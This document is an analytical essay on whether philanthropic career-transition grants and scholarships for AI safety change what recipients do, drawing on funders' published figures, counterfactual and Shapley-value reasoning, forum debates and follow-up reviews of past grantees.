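# Do scholarships and career-transition grants for AI safety change what recipients do?

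## The grants, and what it means for one to make a difference

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. For some years, a few philanthropic funders have paid individuals to enter it. A career-transition grant covers a person's study, living costs or a period of exploration while they move into the field from university or another line of work. People in the field call it an upskilling grant if it pays for some months of self-directed study or practice projects. Most of the funders belong to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time. They hope that recipients will do useful work they would not otherwise have done. This is hard to check because many applicants are already moving into the field.

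### Who pays, and for what

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, launched its programme for individuals in 2020, when it was called Open Philanthropy. The programme began as "early-career funding", intended mainly for graduate study. The funder later renamed it career development and transition funding (CDTF), opened it explicitly to people further on in their careers, and added unpaid internships, independent study, postdocs, professional certificates and periods of exploration to the list of things it would fund. In practice it had already been funding a wide range of things, and it expected graduate study to remain a large fraction of the grants.

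Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes a range of hypothetical applicants, including a final-year undergraduate who wants a PhD in machine learning, a recent physics PhD who would spend six months on a self-guided curriculum, a software engineer studying for information-security certificates, and a professor on a year's sabbatical. The programme also covers biological risks and other work on the long-term future, so not all of its spending is on AI.

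The published totals are hard to add up because they may overlap in 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* puts the February 2021 awards at about $1.77 million over two years. In February 2022, Open Philanthropy announced roughly $4.83 million more under the same title, again over two years. Both figures are estimates, since tuition fees and exchange rates change. A separate running total for grants from 2022 onwards was $6.76 million in November 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions*, and $7.49 million in June 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions*. By mid-2025, the programme had committed about $9.3 million if the running total includes all of the February 2022 award, or about $14.1 million if it includes none of it. None of these announcements gives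 the number of recipients.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) began in 2017 as one of the small-grants funds at EA Funds, which is part of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It paid for research, podcasts, workshops and new organisations as well as upskilling. Two of the 13 grants in the LTFF's *August 2019* (2019) are examples of upskilling grants. Joar Skalse, about to start the last year of a degree in computer science and philosophy at Oxford, received $10,000 to improve his machine learning skills. He wanted to pay for computing power, conferences and staying in Oxford over the vacations, so that he could do productive safety research "sooner than otherwise". Stag Lynn received $23,000 to spend a year learning programming, theoretical neuroscience, game theory and other skills. Alex Zhu, the fund manager who recommended the grant, thought Lynn would contribute more this way than by finishing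 his undergraduate degree or taking a full-time job.

The fund grew a good deal after that. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 327 grants and $12.16 million paid out in the sixteen months from January 2022. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports 141 grants and $5.36 million for the following eleven months. EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants over the fund's whole life, worth just under $35 million, or roughly $42,000 each. That total covers grants of all kinds, so it doesn't measure what the fund spent on career transitions.

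In 2026 the LTFF's managers announced that they were closing the fund. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons. The managers had other projects they thought more valuable, and unusual grants, including some to individuals, created legal work for the Centre for Effective Altruism. A more relevant reason here is that few other funders made grants in AI safety in 2017, whereas several now run high-volume programmes, including some for career transitions. Today's applicants therefore have more alternatives than those the LTFF turned down in 2018, who had few.

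The managers planned to spend about $2.8 million of the remaining money on existing applications and similar projects, and to give a seed grant of about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Individuals can apply to the new fund, whose grants will typically be below $150,000, but its emphasis is different. EA Funds argues that the field already has plenty of support for developing people, including upskilling grants, and much less for starting new organisations.

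BlueDot Impact, better known for its AI safety courses, has also become a substantial funder of individuals. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* offers $20,000 to $200,000 for a full-time move into AI safety or biosecurity, and reports 84 grants so far, worth $5.3 million (about $63,000 each). Smaller requests go to Rapid Grants, which pays up to $20,000 for projects, events or exploration, including living costs. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* reports 1,359 of these smaller grants, worth $4.3 million. BlueDot generally doesn't fund master's degrees and PhDs, which CDTF began by funding. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would evaluate CDTF applications jointly with BlueDot for several weeks, but make the final decisions itself.

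### Counterfactual impact

A funder that wants to know what it got for its money is asking about counterfactual impact: the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes the idea as a subtraction:

Counterfactual impact of an agent = value of the world − value of the world without the agent

For a career grant, the first term is at least partly visible, because someone can look up where the recipient works. The second term is never observed and is easy to get wrong. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, an essay on crediting several organisations for one result, describes the common mistake of removing one actor and assuming everyone else would have done exactly what they did. The correct comparison includes how the others would have responded. If LTFF had turned Skalse down, he could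 have asked another funder, or worked through the same papers more slowly on a laptop.

So the missing grant could have led to several different things, and it helps to keep them apart.

Funding displacement occurs when a grant takes the place of other money the recipient would have found. In two cases, LTFF applicants found other money before the fund had paid them. In the August 2019 round, LTFF recommended a grant to someone who then accepted money from another source. Some years later, while Zhang and colleagues were evaluating a one-year stipend for an independent biosecurity researcher (so not a career-changer), the applicant secured outside funding for most of the period, and LTFF paid only a $17,000 top-up. If LTFF had decided faster, it might well have paid in full and never learned that it was replacing somebody else's grant.

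When one funder displaces another, the displaced money isn't necessarily wasted. The essay on acting in concert gives the example of a charity that spends $1 million on bednets where a government department would otherwise have spent $500,000. The charity's impact is its $1 million of nets, minus the $500,000 of nets the department would have bought, plus the good the department did with the money it kept. Similarly, if LTFF funds someone whom CDTF would otherwise have funded, the recipient's career is the same either way, and the effect of LTFF's grant is whatever CDTF does with the money it saved. CDTF could fund another applicant who is nearly as good, but that would not show up in any follow-up of the person LTFF funded.

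Some people could move into AI safety with no grant from anybody, because they have savings or a partner with a salary, or get hired straight from their old job. Whether someone would move without a grant is a separate question from whether they could get funding elsewhere. CDTF looks for applicants who cannot find sufficient funding elsewhere, but an engineer can honestly meet that condition and still plan to quit her job whether or not she gets the grant. Conversely, a graduate with two offers of funding might never have moved without at least one of them. In that case, neither offer makes a difference on its own, since the other would have been enough, but the two together do.

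Acceleration is the part of a grant's effect that comes from someone making the same move sooner, and often it is the only effect anyone claims. Skalse already planned to do safety research after his degree. Bryce Cai, a CDTF recipient, estimates that he would have made the move several months later without his grant. BlueDot Impact tells applicants that their transition need not be impossible without the money, and asks what the grant would change about its timing, focus, ambition, quality or likelihood. An acceleration of six months gains six months of somebody's work, possibly at a time when that work is unusually valuable, but this is much less than a career.

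The last question is whether someone equally good would have filled the job anyway. This is replaceability, and it concerns the world more than the recipient. A grant can change a person's life completely but hardly change the field, if the recipient takes a post that the runner-up could have filled just as well. In Sempere's stylised example, one post produces 100 units of value and several qualified applicants would otherwise sit idle. Any one of them has a counterfactual impact of zero, since the next in line would produce the same 100. Real runners-up are seldom idle and seldom exactly as good. If the runner-up goes to another safety organisation and displaces someone there, the gain occurs wherever the chain of displacement ends. An independent researcher who starts a new line of work fills no existing post, so has no obvious runner-up. Replaceability therefore varies a lot from grant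 to grant, and it depends on whether the field is short of people or short of jobs.

### When several funders claim the same person

Alexandra Souly, another past recipient whom Coefficient Giving describes, was a software engineer at Microsoft. She took a BlueDot course, received a CDTF grant that paid for a master's degree at University College London, interned at a research centre in Berkeley and then joined what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that she would have stayed in software engineering if any one of the course, the grant or the internship had been missing. BlueDot, Coefficient Giving and the research centre could then each truthfully say that she would not have moved without them. Their counterfactual impacts would add up to three careers, although only one person changed career.

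*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* denies that this is a paradox. Each claim compares the actual world with a different imaginary one: a world without the course, without the grant, or without the internship. To find their combined effect, we compare the actual world with one that lacks all three, and the difference is again one career. The separate claims are all true, but it is a mistake to add them up.

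Double counting is easy when money passes through more than one funder. Bergal and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of LTFF's funding in 2022. If LTFF could not have made a particular grant that year without Open Philanthropy's contribution, both funders may count the recipient as a success, and a reader who adds up their successes will count the recipient twice. Claiming full credit can also understate the cost of a success. In Sempere's example, four parties must each spend $5,000 to save a life. Each can report saving a life for $5,000, but saving another life costs $20,000.

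Sempere's remedy is the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory that splits the total among the parties so that their shares add up to the whole. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe it as each party's expected contribution when the parties arrive in a random order. In the Souly case, nothing happens until the course, the grant and the internship are all in place, so the last to arrive contributes the whole career and the other two contribute nothing. Each comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third.

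It also deals with the opposite trouble, where each funder's counterfactual impact is zero even though the applicant needed a grant from one of them. Take one applicant and two funders, either of whom would pay if the other did not. Remove one funder and the person still moves, so neither makes a difference alone. Remove both and the person stays put. In a random ordering the applicant completes the set unless he or she arrives first, which gives a share of two thirds, and the funders get a sixth each. Sempere's hiring example has the same structure, with one employer and several interchangeable candidates. With three candidates the employer gets 75 of the 100 units and each candidate 8.33. (Sempere's figure for seven candidates, 85.71 to the employer, is actually the value for six; for seven it is 87.5.)

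Sempere thinks funders should maximise Shapley value rather than counterfactual impact, because people who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can achieve less between them. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can fund a joint project that needs both donations and yields 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that yields 10. If both give to the joint project, each can claim all 15 units as counterfactual impact, which looks better than 10, but the total is 15 when it could have been 20. A defender of counterfactual impact can reply that Alice has overlooked an option, because if she would talk to Bob first, they could fund the two separate projects instead.

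For deciding whether to make a grant, the plain counterfactual seems a better guide than the Shapley value, provided the funder has considered how others would respond. In the case of the two willing funders, the Shapley value gives a sixth of the credit to a funder who pays for someone the other was certain to support, even though the payment changed nothing about that person's career. The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a party. If Souly's university is added to the list of necessary conditions, the grant's share drops from a third to a quarter, although its effect is the same. The calculation also requires an estimate of what every possible combination of parties would have achieved. Côté and Steuwer, who write about aid charities, think that evaluators there never have that much information, and with career grants it is already hard to estimate what would have happened without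 a single grant. The Shapley value becomes useful later, when someone adds up the reports of several funders and wants to know what the field got for all the money.

### An invented example

The following numbers are made up to show how far apart the different counts can be. A funder makes grants of $50,000 and judges each over five years. Without a grant, 50% of applicants move into AI safety now, 20% move a year later and 30% never move. With a grant, 80% move now and 20% never do. Someone who moves now does five years of work in the period, and someone who moves a year later does four.

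Recipients go on to do 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 years of work per grant, which comes to $12,500 per year of work. But without a grant, applicants would have done (0.5 × 5) + (0.2 × 4) = 3.3 years. The grant therefore adds 0.7 years, at a cost of about $71,000 per additional year. If a substitute would have supplied half the value of that work anyway, the gain falls to 0.35 years and the cost rises to about $143,000 per additional year.

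It is easiest to see where the 0.7 comes from with ten applicants side by side. The simplest way to get from the one set of percentages to the other is this:

| Applicants | Without the grant | With the grant | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Move now | Move now | 0 |
| 2 | Move a year later | Move now | 2 |
| 1 | Never moves | Moves now | 5 |
| 2 | Never move | Never move | 0 |

Ten grants cost $500,000 and buy seven extra years of AI safety work. Five of those years (0.5 of the 0.7 years per grant) come from the one recipient who would never have moved into the field without a grant. The other two years come from two recipients who move sooner because of the money. Of the remaining seven recipients, five were moving now anyway and two never move, so the grants don't change what they do. The grants to those five are not entirely wasted if another funder would have paid for them and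 now spends that money well elsewhere.

Counting over a longer period lowers the cost per year gained. Over ten years, the two latecomers still gain one year each, while the person who would never have moved gains ten. The total rises to twelve years and the cost of each year falls to about $42,000, assuming that people who move also stay.

Even if eight in ten recipients still end up working in the field, the cost of an additional year depends heavily on the guess about what they would otherwise have done. If 60% would have moved now, 20% a year later and 20% never, the gain shrinks to 0.2 years and an additional year costs $250,000. If 40% would have moved now, 20% a year later and 40% never, the gain is 1.2 years and the cost is back to about $42,000. These guesses are only ten points either side of the original, yet one cost is six times the other. A funder who only looked up where its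 recipients work would see the same eight in ten in both cases.

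## Screening applicants before paying, and the dispute over scholarships

Before paying, a funder has to guess what each applicant would do without a grant. The easiest thing to check is whether somebody else has offered the applicant money, so funders' published rules are mostly about funding displacement.

### Rules about other money

Coefficient Giving warns CDTF applicants that it may turn down promising people who have secured equivalent support elsewhere. It makes an exception if the other funding comes with significant restrictions or requirements, such as limits on a graduate student's research topic or an obligation to teach. The exception is sensible because a student whose stipend ties her to another branch of machine learning will do a PhD with or without CDTF, but may need its money to work on AI safety. Sometimes the grant mainly gives recipients more time for their studies.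 Cecil Abungu, who received a CDTF grant towards a PhD on law and AI at Cambridge, said that without it he would probably have had to do other kinds of work to pay for the degree.

Recipients must also report other income they receive during the grant. Under a policy Open Philanthropy wrote before it changed its name, nobody may by default hold two awards for the same purpose over the same period, unless the other funder intends its money as a supplement. A recipient who takes a full-time job halfway through an independent-study grant returns half the money. One who joins a paid bootcamp or mentorship programme pauses the grant, normally for no more than six months in total. Part-time work extends the grant by a week for every 40 hours worked. For example, someone with $30,000 for six months of full-time study who takes a 20-hour-a-week job for the last two months loses about a month of study.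 She then either studies for a seventh month on the same money or returns $5,000.

These rules recover money when a recipient gets income from another source during the grant. They recover nothing from a recipient who would have made the move on her savings, because she has no other income to report. They may also hide some displacement, because a recipient who knows she would lose the first award if she won a second has little reason to keep applying, and then nobody learns whether another funder would have paid.

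The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, offers *Technical PhD Fellowships* that cover five years of tuition and fees, a stipend of $40,000 a year in the US, UK and Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses. Existing PhD students are eligible if they "would not otherwise have funding to work on AI existential safety research", meaning research on how AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. As with CDTF's exception, the condition concerns funding for this topic, so a student with a stipend for something else could qualify. People who have not yet started a PhD need only plan to work on the subject, so the wording doesn't exclude someone whose university has already offered to pay.

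FLI also tries to influence what fellows do afterwards. Fellows must agree to donate half their gross pay to charity if, within two years of finishing the fellowship, they join a company that is racing to build human-level AI and not pushing for strong regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. It took no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the programme.

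### The undergraduate scholarship

Open Philanthropy also ran a scholarship for undergraduates, who were years away from a job in AI safety, and tried to pay only where the money would matter. Coefficient Giving's *Undergraduate Scholarships* describes the third and last round, for students starting in 2024. Applicants needed exceptional academic records and an interest in using their careers to do as much good as possible. They had to be applying to one of eight American universities, including Stanford, Chicago and Berkeley, or to Oxford, Cambridge or Imperial College London, and they could not count as domestic students there.

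The funder chose international students because far fewer scholarships are open to them and they pay higher fees in Britain. Most of the American universities on the list also consider financial need when they select international students, so an outside scholarship could help a student get in as well as pay the fees.

The funder normally refused to pay for seven other American colleges: Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Yale, Amherst, Dartmouth and Bowdoin. These colleges ignore international applicants' finances when deciding whom to admit, then cover the full financial need of those they take, so a scholarship would have done less for students there. Checking a college's aid policy is better than asking applicants whether they need the money, because applicants can exaggerate their need. The funder also asked for details of family finances.

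In 2022/23, the programme made seven awards, five to people applying to American universities and two to people applying only to British ones. It then raised its bar significantly, and for the next round it expected to make at most two awards for the US and two to four for the UK, possibly with some overlap. It has since closed permanently, with no awards for students entering university in 2025 or later. Coefficient Giving gave no reason in its notice. Open Philanthropy (2022) put the cost of that year's scholarships at about $2.23 million, but that figure covers the first round. The seven awards were made in the second, so the cost per student can't be calculated from these numbers.

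This screening tests only whether the student would attend that university without the scholarship, not whether they would go on to work on AI safety. Even if none of the seven could otherwise have afforded Stanford or Oxford, they would have studied somewhere else, presumably with the same wish to do good, and some might have reached the field from there. Others may go to Stanford and choose an unrelated career, such as surgery. The scholarship could therefore have changed where all seven studied without changing anyone's career. The funder also wanted more people working on global catastrophic risks in general, not only on AI safety.

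Critics on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, mostly objected to the cost. One commenter thought it would be far cheaper to help students get into Harvard, or another college with generous aid, than to pay their tuition elsewhere. A staff member replied that the scholars generally knew they should apply to such colleges. The programme already offered admissions counselling to everyone who met its standard, and it was open to paying for it for some who narrowly missed.

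Other commenters wanted the scholarships to fund study at cheaper universities. One pointed out that a year's tuition at Brown, then about $76,000, would pay for up to four students to live and study at ETH Zurich. Another estimated that four years at Harvard cost more than $300,000, enough to put 50 students through top African universities. Staff answered that most of the very best universities are in the US and UK, that studying there opens careers in the English-speaking world, and that ETH teaches its undergraduates in German. They conceded that the list of universities involved debatable judgements.

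The critics are right that the same money could educate more people. Whether it would produce more AI safety work depends on how much a famous university adds to a talented student's career, and neither side had evidence on that. Another advantage of admissions help is that the college pays for the degree. But the place and the financial aid would otherwise have gone to another student, so the gain depends on the coached student doing more good than that student would have.

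### PhD scholarships

Many people have already chosen a field by the time they apply for PhDs, so a funder has less to guess about their intentions. Another EA Forum post argued for general PhD scholarships in AI safety. Funders already supported doctoral students at Oxford, early-career researchers at the university's Future of Humanity Institute and a few independent researchers. The post's author thought AI safety PhD students were not much weaker on average than these groups, and so should be worth funding too.

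The obvious objection is that scholarships would replace funding students would have received anyway. One commenter understood that good PhD candidates, especially in the US, rarely go without funding. The author could reply with the post's main argument, that students who bring their own funding have more freedom to negotiate for the best supervisor and the topic they want. The commenter doubted that funding gives students much freedom, because they usually need to work on something that excites their supervisor if they want much support. In response, the author proposed funding students who choose supervisors already interested in safety.

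That reply answers the objection but concedes part of the original argument, since a supervisor who cares about safety would probably let students work on it anyway. The scholarship matters most when such a supervisor would take on another student but has no money for one. The author did not claim that this was common. The proposal was for at most three scholarships a year, and the author thought it should be judged by how much good the next unfunded student would do, even if most students had funding.

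Another worry is that if universities fund the strongest candidates, the people still looking for money will tend to be weaker. The author proposed paying only for students who got into a top-ten university. This would keep standards up, but if the commenter is right about PhD funding, those students are the least likely to need a scholarship.

Catherine, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI programme, disputed the claim about average quality. She argued that a large group can contain a strong subgroup and still be much weaker on average, and that most holders of Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship were not early-career safety researchers. The author then left those fellows out of the comparison but maintained that the other groups were no stronger than safety students at good universities.

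FLI's fellowship, which is close to what the post proposed, gives a little evidence about applicants' quality. A reviewer of its applications reports in *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute* that most of those they read were outstanding. Of the 15 past winners FLI lists, 13 are at Berkeley, Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Oxford or Cambridge. So the fellowship doesn't seem to have been left with weak candidates. But many people that good would presumably have had other offers, in which case they could have done a PhD without FLI's money, and it only gave them a freer choice of topic.

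### What applicants learn to say

Applicants who read CDTF's funding criteria can see that it may reject people with equivalent support, which gives them a reason to play down other offers or delay looking for them until CDTF has decided. Large awards also attract people who want the money and will claim whatever interest the funder is looking for.

In April 2022, when effective altruist funders had a great deal to spend, a forum user called CitizenTen (2022) warned in *The Vultures Are Circling* that people were starting to fake an interest in the right causes to get grants. According to the post, people online were telling each other that they could get money this way, and groups had formed to work out how to game applications. CitizenTen opposed responding with stricter funding, loyalty tests or fewer grants to young people. When readers asked for evidence, CitizenTen conceded that it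 was hearsay and anecdotes, and that the problem was not yet at all common. We therefore can't use the post to estimate how many recipients were insincere. Even without better evidence, it is plausible that larger awards with looser conditions give people more reason to fake an interest.

CitizenTen's main example was the Atlas Fellowship, a summer programme in California for talented secondary-school students, with a $50,000 scholarship. By July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*, it had received $5 million each from Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Atlas sought young talent rather than moving adults into AI safety, so it resembles career-transition grants only in the incentives it created. In *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, its organisers said that much of the world's talent was stuck at school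 trying to impress Harvard, and that money would let these students work on something that mattered.

CitizenTen had described the scholarship as having no strings attached. An Atlas cofounder replied that it was for educational purposes only. Readers then pointed to Atlas's FAQ, which allowed spending on travel, technology and living costs during unpaid internships, and let fellows take the whole sum at once after they turned 18. Limiting the money to educational purposes restrains honest fellows but would do little to stop someone who had lied to get in.

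The argument resumed in February 2023, when a rejected applicant asked on the forum why teenagers needed $50,000 each. The applicant guessed that half as much would attract 80–90% of the same people, and had heard from friends in the programme that many fellows' parents could already pay for university. A fellow replied with an internal poll of 50 to 60 respondents, in which seven had parents who were paying for everything, nine already had full scholarships, and 36 said that a full scholarship would help their career or let them borrow less. Another commenter objected that fellows had every reason to say a scholarship would help if there was even a small chance that saying so would get them one. CDTF applicants have a similar incentive to understate what other money they can find.

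One defender of Atlas replied that students with rich parents are harder to attract because they don't need the money, so a programme that wants them has to offer more. On this view the $50,000 was a form of advertising, and the question is whether a smaller sum would have attracted the same people. Atlas offered $10,000 in 2023. Comparing that year's applicants with the earlier year's would have helped somewhat, although by then the programme was better known and FTX had collapsed.

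The Atlas Fellowship wound down that November. Its *November 2023 Update* (2023) explains that funders were no longer likely to support growth to hundreds of students a year, that the programme had been less successful than its cofounder had hoped, and that he and other staff expected to do more good by working on AI safety. He did not mention insincere applicants, so the closure doesn't support CitizenTen's warning.

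The prospect of new money has revived the same worry. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* recalls the 2022 argument because people who work in AI are expected to donate. *Maybe this will sound impolite, but are we now in the vulture-feeding business?* cites a forecast of $37 billion to $100 billion in new philanthropy, and its author fears that announcing such sums will attract outright scammers.

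### People no one else would fund

LTFF also argued more generally that its grants made a difference because few other funders would consider the people it supported. One of its fund managers said in late 2024 that most large funders would not make grants below a few hundred thousand dollars, some accepted applications only at certain times of year, and many avoided unusual or controversial work. LTFF took applications all year from individuals without an institution. For much technical safety research, it was the most obvious place to apply, and sometimes the only one. The manager estimated that $1 million a year would pay for about ten years of one person's work. Split evenly, it would support five to ten people in training or transition and two to five full-time independent researchers.

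The argument is stronger for unusual research projects than for career changes. Open Philanthropy's safety grants to organisations were large, but its CDTF programme made small grants to individuals, and one reader asked why LTFF shouldn't mostly leave early-career applicants to CDTF. The manager acknowledged that other organisations had begun to help people change careers, including BlueDot and MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. LTFF therefore expected to fund fewer beginners and more people who were mid-career or already had some training. More than two thirds of a typical MATS cohort were already applying to LTFF.

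Being the only willing funder has a drawback. Other funders sometimes have a good reason for passing over a fairly well-known project, as Linch (2023) noted in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* while working for LTFF as a volunteer and occasional contractor. If CDTF and BlueDot have both rejected someone, a third funder can be fairly sure that its grant won't displace theirs, but it also has some evidence that the applicant is weak, so it needs to know why they said no. Someone CDTF turned down for having equivalent money elsewhere may be excellent but not need the grant, while someone it turned down for a poor plan may need the grant badly but achieve little with it.

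## What follow-up of past recipients has found

A funder that has guessed what applicants would do without a grant can later check what recipients did. Few funders have published the results, and most of the evidence comes from quick searches, surveys and recipients' own accounts.

### Looking up recipients

The most systematic public review of LTFF's early grants is Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). Sempere searched Google, the EA Forum and the LessWrong forum for information about people and projects that LTFF had funded at least two years earlier. He reviewed 23 grants worth $803,650. Six had gone better than expected, five about as well as expected, three less well than hoped, and three had failed. He found too little information to judge the other six, which accounted for 36% of the money. He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a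 conflict of interest.

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations, and the share would be 74% if all six grants with unknown outcomes had gone well. Sempere gives a success rate of 30 to 40%, which is closer to the successful grants' share of the money (41%) than to their share of the number of grants. He found this rate a little disappointing but thought it might mean that LTFF was taking about the right amount of risk. He had first assumed that people with nothing online had produced nothing, but when he followed up with some of them, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

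Sempere compared each project with what he would have expected of it, not with what would have happened without the grant. He published only two of his assessments. One was of a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles's average audience per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But Miles, as Sempere noted, was already making videos and had about $12,000 a year from supporters, so he might have made many of the same videos without the grant. The other published assessment was of a community centre in Moscow. Neither grant paid for a career change. Sempere kept the remaining assessments private to avoid hurting people, so we can't separate the results of the upskilling grants from the rest.

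He also noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to get much better results. Looking at past work helps a funder pick people who will succeed, but someone who has been doing the work unpaid is also more likely to continue without a grant. A funder that backed only people with a track record could therefore raise its success rate while having less effect on what recipients do.

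In 2023, a reader asked LTFF's managers what fraction of upskilling recipients were doing useful work in their subject several years later. A manager replied that there was no public data, but that light internal checks suggested the grants often sped people up and got them into valuable work, sometimes outside the area they had studied. The manager hoped to share data within a few months and wanted outside groups to do most of the evaluation, to reduce bias.

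That evaluation doesn't seem to have appeared. *Closing the LTFF* gives no outcome figures for upskilling grants, and EA Funds calls the fund "highly impactful" but gives none either. The fund's successor has promised quarterly reports with impact assessments, the first by the end of 2026.

Caleb Parikh, who led LTFF, looked up about 18 people who had received early-career grants and found that at least 14 were doing work he considered clearly relevant to AI safety, effective altruism or global catastrophic risks (*All of calebp's Comments + Replies*). He couldn't quickly tell what the other four were doing, but he spent less than 20 minutes on the check and didn't email anyone. He didn't explain how he chose the 18.

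Parikh's check comes closest to answering whether the grants change what recipients do. It makes it unlikely that most of these recipients took the money and disappeared, but it can't show what the grants changed. Another forum user replied that LTFF's recipients are the most persistent and accomplished of its applicants, and so the least likely to drop out. The figure of 14 could therefore reflect whom LTFF selected rather than the effect of its grants.

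### Asking people in the field what brought them there

In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were already in the field or seemed likely to enter it, and asked what had influenced their careers.

The first survey was by invitation only, and 217 people answered. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that staff and advisers mostly invited people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good, and that the answers are "primarily data about success stories". Rose thinks most of the influences recorded date from 2015 to 2018. CDTF didn't exist then and LTFF had barely begun to fund individuals, so the survey contains almost no evidence about career-transition grants. It is more useful as a test of whether people can report what influenced them.

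Open Philanthropy asked respondents to think of anything since their teens that had increased their expected positive impact beyond what was normal for their peers, and to choose the four most important factors. Later it showed them a list of 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups, and asked how much each had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy ranked 13th or 15th on the measures based on unprompted answers, and first or second on those based on the list.

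Open Philanthropy advised readers to mostly ignore its own high ranking, because it could see who had given each answer and some respondents may have been crediting it for other things on the list that it paid for. It also looked closely at 50 respondents' answers and found that about a fifth had named one organisation, author or group among their top four factors but preferred a different one when choosing from the list. It suspected that people asked whether an organisation helped them sometimes answer the easier question of whether they like it. A funder that asks its own recipients whether their grants helped faces the same problem.

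The 2023 survey's published table covers 329 respondents. Without prompting, 60% of them listed among their top four influences at least one programme or organisation that Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team was funding. The most common were university groups (25%), the careers charity 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%). Only 14 people (4%) named Open Philanthropy itself, and they may have meant a grant, a job there or advice from its staff. LTFF doesn't appear in the table, whose smallest entries have five mentions each.

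This doesn't show that career grants rarely matter. Far fewer people receive one than attend a conference or join a university group, and people asked about influences may name whoever persuaded them rather than whoever funded them. We can't infer a success rate either. Even if all 14 people who named Open Philanthropy owed their careers to CDTF grants, they could be 14 of 20 recipients or 14 of 200. The survey results would look the same, because most recipients who never reached the field would not have been invited. The survey also can't distinguish people who needed the grant to enter the field from those who valued it but would have entered anyway.

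A grantmaker on the capacity-building team concluded from the two surveys and a set of personal stories that deliberate efforts often make a large difference to people's careers, and that some fairly simple efforts do so reliably, even though careers might seem to depend on too many accidents for anyone to steer them. The surveys support the first claim, since so many people independently named the same few programmes. The second is harder to support, because reliability depends on how many people went through those programmes and did something else.

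The conclusion is also weaker for individual grants than for the programmes people named most. The grantmaker speculated that events and programmes work by getting people who had only read about the problem online to seriously consider changing careers. Someone who applies to CDTF with a plan and a budget is already doing that. A grant could still matter a great deal to an applicant who can't afford to act on the plan, but a survey in which university groups ranked highest is not much evidence of that.

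### What recipients say about their own grants

Coefficient Giving's CDTF page profiles four recipients, all of whom went on to work related to AI safety. Only one, Bryce Cai, estimated how long he would have been delayed without a grant, which he put at several months. His grant may also have changed what he worked on. He had planned to spend it on introductory safety projects, but the funding let him take an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, instead. The internship became a full-time job testing what AI systems can do in biology.

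When Cecil Abungu said he would probably have had to do other work, he was referring to his second grant, which was for his PhD. His first, in 2020, paid for the year in which he moved from constitutional law to AI governance. That makes it more likely to have changed his career, but there is no account of what he would have done without it. Robi Rahman had already decided to leave his old career when he received four months of part-time support while finishing a master's degree in data science. He later worked at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Coefficient Giving describes how the money helped him and Alexandra Souly but doesn't estimate what they would have done without it.

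Another former recipient, who went on to make grants, said much the same as Cai: they would probably have reached AI governance eventually, but a CDTF grant and a fellowship made them useful much sooner. Coefficient Giving's staff published the remark to encourage more people to work on developing talent, so they had no reason to choose one that claimed only a small effect.

These accounts suggest that acceleration is common among the successes. They can't show how common it is among all recipients, and a funder that picks its most impressive recipients may well be picking the people who needed funding least. It also isn't obvious which way recipients are biased. Gratitude or the hope of another grant would lead them to exaggerate the funder's role, but people also like to think they would have succeeded on their own.

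Statements made before a grant is awarded can be more informative. Jay Bailey was a software engineer with over three years' experience when he asked LTFF for a six-month upskilling grant. He gave the fund three figures, equal to 50%, 75% and 100% of his salary as a contractor, and said he wasn't sure he would accept the lowest. LTFF paid 75%. It seems unlikely that he would have left paid work to study full-time without funding, although an applicant negotiating over money has some reason to sound reluctant. He was already halfway through a machine-learning course in his spare time, so he might have kept studying more slowly without the grant.

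Five months into the grant, Bailey was accepted by MATS for two months of research in Berkeley. He thought that he would have needed much longer to learn the same material without the grant, and that he probably wouldn't have got into MATS if he hadn't been free to change his study plan midway. He has since worked at the UK AI Security Institute, and MATS's *Jay Bailey* now lists him at Arcadia Impact. He later wrote that he had planned to leave the field if he failed to find a job in it and failed twice to get funding. If he already had this plan when he first approached LTFF, one rejection would not have made him give up.

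### Paying student organisers

Open Philanthropy has also surveyed students it paid to run effective altruism and AI safety groups at universities, asking what the money changed. These stipends paid for part-time work, so they resemble career-transition grants only in that individuals received money for something others did unpaid. Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, reports that stipends on average raised organisers' motivation, the hours they worked and how effective they felt, and that some would not have organised at all without one. Rose calls the overall effect substantive but not enormous, without giving numbers.

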